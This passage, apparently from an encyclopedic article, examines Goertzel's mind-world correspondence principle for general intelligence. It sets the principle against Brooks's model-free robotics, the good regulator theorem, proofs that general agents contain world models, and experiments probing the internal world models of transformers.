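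After the principle appeared, its main use was to interpret the design of CogPrime. Goertzel and colleagues write that CogPrime can be interpreted reasonably well as an attempt to make sequences of mind-states correspond to sequences of world-states, for everyday human goals and environments. They report that the theory also helped in "tweaking" the design, but they do not name a change there or claim to have derived CogPrime from the theory. Goertzel and Monroe similarly suggest that combining symbolic networks with neural networks might correspond to the interaction of different aspects of human tasks and environments, though one could say much the same of many other designs.

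OpenCog's results are a poor test of the principle. Its design did not come from the principle, so success would not confirm it. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because Goertzel and colleagues argue that an AI that needs ten components might do hardly anything with only six or seven.

The 2021 review connects theory and design more closely. In it, Goertzel starts from general intelligence in the abstract and adds assumptions until he arrives at key elements of OpenCog Hyperon, the new version of the system. He expects to derive essential properties of its programming language and knowledge representation from the theory. The review restates the idea of matching regularities in mind and world, but its summary of 23 key points omits the principle. The points about intelligence under limited resources instead emphasise cognitive synergy and the algebraic properties of mental operations.

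## Must a capable agent mirror its world?

Nobody has proved the principle, and hardly anyone has criticised it in print. In *Toward a General Theory of Feasible General Intelligence*, Goertzel admitted that his papers contained no deep theorems. He didn't think this was because none existed. He had not taken the time to look, and he hoped others would if he never did. In 2013, the abstract of *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle* still left a precise theorem for later. Crossref, which tracks citations between scholarly publications, records one citation of that paper. This is probably an undercount, since such registries miss many preprints and Goertzel cites the paper in the 2021 review, but a few more citations would still indicate little debate.

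Philosophers, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have long argued about whether a capable agent must mirror its world, and this question has been explored much more than Goertzel's principle itself. They were not replying to Goertzel, so each argument has to be examined separately to see how far it applies to the principle.

### Acting without a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues write in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that later developments have largely supported Brooks, because agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated organisms, have also produced many agents that succeed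 with no apparent model.

Goertzel's formal principle doesn't require the kind of model that Brooks rejected. Suppose a hospital robot with no map follows a painted line, swerves around obstacles and stops at a beacon on the ward. If its internal state depends only on its current sensor readings, and those depend only on where it is, then it goes through the same internal states on the second half of a trip whatever happened on the first half, so the principle's composition condition holds exactly. A robot that plans its whole route in advance would probably meet this condition less well, because its early steps depend on its destination.

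A lookup table that lists an action for every possible history of observations is a better counterexample. If each row counts as a separate mental state, the robot's states between the lift and the ward will depend on everything it did beforehand. Composition then fails, however well the robot behaves. But such tables quickly become far too big. With four possible observations per step, a table for ten-step histories has about a million rows, and one for thirty-step histories has about 10^18. Goertzel's restriction to limited resources therefore rules them out, except for tasks so small that a table may use the fewest resources of any solution.

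Brooks's view is a stronger objection to the 2017 wording, which requires a mind to share its environment's high-level patterns. The line-following robot contains nothing like the hospital's hierarchy of buildings, floors and rooms. Goertzel and Monroe could answer that the robot isn't generally intelligent either, since it would fail at any errand without a painted line. That answer depends on the assumption that general intelligence requires a model of the world.

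### Correspondence is cheap

If the robot's route has five stops and a shelf holds five books, the order of the books corresponds to the order of the stops. The robot doesn't use the books, so the match doesn't help explain its deliveries. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that structural correspondences are everywhere, so one thing cannot represent another merely by sharing its structure. Williams traces this worry to at least 1928. The constant map is an extreme case of such a correspondence because it fits every mind to every world.

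Most philosophers who explain representation by structure reply that a correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it. Williams quotes a version of this condition from Lee and Calder, which requires that some component of the system resemble the things that matter to a task and that success depend on how closely it resembles them. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite one another, and several models of route-planning suggest that the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, scrambling the connections should make the rat choose worse routes, whereas shuffling the books would not affect the robot.

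This is a good reply, and Goertzel's definitions partly reflect it, because the path transfer function depends on how the mind behaves. But an internal state can accompany an event without being useful. The robot's battery voltage might fall steadily along its route, and so track its progress, without affecting its decisions. Requiring the robot to use the correspondence would exclude both the battery and the constant map. It would also make the principle harder to test, since an investigator would have to disrupt the correspondence and see whether performance suffers.

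Artificial systems can represent a structure without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available language models long random walks over a hidden grid, with an arbitrary word standing for each square. As the walks went on, the models' internal vectors came to reflect the grid, so that neighbouring squares had closer vectors. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, which the models had to apply to a new word. On a four-by-four grid they were right only about 40% of the time. Some of them exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" when it is present but plays no causal role in the response. A test that looked only for shared structure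 would count these models as matching their world, even though they often failed to use that structure.

### Minds without fixed goals

Weinbaum and Veitas's *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2015) challenges the principle's reliance on goals. Goertzel and Monroe describe its central idea as a capacity for "self-transcendence" through interaction with the wider world. On this view, the most important thing a system does is change itself until it understands the world in new ways and finds new goals. Goertzel and Monroe present this as an alternative to defining intelligence by success at goals, a definition they think captures only part of what is interesting about humans, dolphins and crows.

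A goal-weighted approximate functor gets its weights from a set of goals. If the goals keep changing, so does the assessment of how well the same mind matches its world, as it did when the hospital robot's deliveries moved to the storeroom. Goertzel could answer that the principle applies at each moment to whatever goals the mind has then. That would preserve the principle, but the principle would not explain how a mind acquires a new goal.

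A stronger answer is that a mind that may adopt new goals can't know in advance which features of its world will matter, so it has reason to track more than its present goals require. Open-ended intelligence would therefore call for more correspondence, though how much more depends on the mind's resources. Goertzel and Monroe endorse both ideas in the same short paper but don't discuss how they fit together.

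This dispute has an older form. Herbert Spencer believed that states of mind often correspond to external conditions because they help organisms adapt to those conditions. John Dewey wanted to replace the idea of correspondence altogether, and emphasised that thought transforms the world. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *The question of correspondence*, considers the role of thought in changing the world the more fundamental disagreement and sides with Dewey on it.

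The painted line in the hospital illustrates Dewey's point. Whoever painted it made the building easier to navigate, so the robot could manage with a simpler mind. The principle still holds, because the robot has to fit the building as it now is. But a theory that derives the right mind from a given world is incomplete if capable minds partly choose what their world is like.

### The good regulator theorem

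The closest thing to an early proof is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, a regulator responds to each state of a system, and the state and response together produce an outcome. A good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system. Such an image is little more than a rule that assigns one response to each state.

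Suppose a door is locked half the time, and a robot can tell whether it is locked before choosing to push it or use a key. A robot that always chooses correctly gets through every time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0. One that always pushes gets through half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. But a robot that always chooses wrongly never gets through, so the entropy is also 0. If the door is never locked, always pushing is optimal, and the robot's "model" of the door is a constant.

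Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby proved less than they claimed in their title, because the theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Richens and colleagues object that a constant response is not evidence of a model.

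It does resemble Goertzel's conjecture in two ways. Its map runs from the system to the regulator, as Goertzel's runs from world to mind, and its preference for simplicity is a rough stand-in for limited resources. But it concerns single responses, so it has no bearing on whether sequences compose, and it allows the same constant map that Goertzel's definitions allow.

Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator, including those that can't observe their whole environment. They consider deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. An observer specifies a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment. The agent counts as a good regulator if this set has a non-empty subset, R, that the agent and environment never leave once their joint state is in it. The observer can then interpret the agent, when in state x, as believing that the environment is in one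 of the states that R pairs with x.

Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating off at 24 and on at 20. R pairs "on" with 20 to 23 degrees and "off" with 21 to 24. An observer can treat those ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, and these beliefs update consistently. For example, if the heating is on and the temperature has not reached 24, the next state is still "on" and the room is still between 20 and 23.

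These beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief. They also stress that the model depends partly on the observer, who chooses what counts as the agent, its goal and the set R.

The result is more useful to Goertzel as a warning than as support, because it shows that an agent with almost no internal structure can achieve a goal indefinitely if its environment brings the goal about. Virgo and colleagues expect richer models in agents that are "intertwined" with their surroundings, such as a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. They leave a full account of that idea for later, but it might supply the condition Goertzel's principle needs to exclude inert minds.

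### What general agents must know

Richens and colleagues prove a more demanding result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state and chooses its actions deterministically. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

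The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the lift arrives when the robot presses the button. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with action a and have the lift arrive on at most k of the next 100 presses, or start with action b and have the lift arrive on more than k. The robot's first action reveals which outcome its policy treats as more likely. If it switches from b to a when k reaches about 70, the lift arrives about 70% of the time.

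For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and 0.01 for n = 5,001. Rare events are harder to recover. With P = 0.01 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy. The theorem also does not apply to the line-following robot, which has only one task. Brooks may therefore be right about agents with narrow or short-sighted goals but wrong about general agents, at least if a model that is only implicit in behaviour counts as a model.

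The result supports part of Goertzel's idea by showing that broad competence at long tasks requires information about how the world works, but it doesn't establish the principle. The proof concerns only the policy, so it would also apply to a gigantic lookup table with the same policy. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The proof also sets no limit on the agent's resources.

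Limited resources might close part of this gap. Cifuentes (2026) observes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with n. No real agent could store a separate answer for each goal, so it would have to derive its answers from a shared source, and a compact model of the environment is an obvious candidate. A proof would still have to show that such a model is the only candidate and that its structure carries over to the sequence of mental states.

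Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. (Above that, an agent could choose between the two bets by flipping a coin, which reveals nothing.) The theorem holds even when the agent can't fully observe its environment, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. After the first action, the agent can do no better than wander at random until the required events occur. Cifuentes warns that this result might not hold if taking time were penalized. That is a serious limitation for Goertzel's principle, which is about achieving goals efficiently.

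### Predicting without the underlying law

Experiments can test what a capable system has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for a formula that summarised its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance.

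They ran a related test on models trained on the board game Othello. They trained each model further on small datasets in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board and distinguish games that lead to different ones. On scores where 1 is perfect, the transformer already trained on Othello got 0.70 for treating identical boards the same way and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with no earlier Othello training got 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play legal moves had evidently not taught the model to use the board as a basis for new tasks.

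These results are consistent with mind-world correspondence, because Goertzel's principle requires a match only where it matters to the agent's goals. The orbit model's task was to predict positions, and Kepler's ellipses are enough for that without any notion of force. The Othello results fit the principle even better. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The models had kept the differences that their original task rewarded and blurred the others. These findings support the principle only mildly, because almost any account of learning would predict them, and the tests did not measure whether internal sequences compose.

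A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), raises a harder problem for Goertzel. It traced part of the orbit model's failure to its input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the transformer could see. With a long window, it fitted an ellipse to the whole history and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, but with a short window it computed forces from the most recent positions, as Newton would.

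The planets and the goal were the same in both cases, and both solutions reflect something real about orbits. The same environment and goal were therefore compatible with at least two very different internal structures. The length of the window, which limited the transformer's access to the past, determined which one it learned. Goertzel's principle refers to limited resources only in general terms, so to predict a mind's structure it would also have to specify which resources are scarce.
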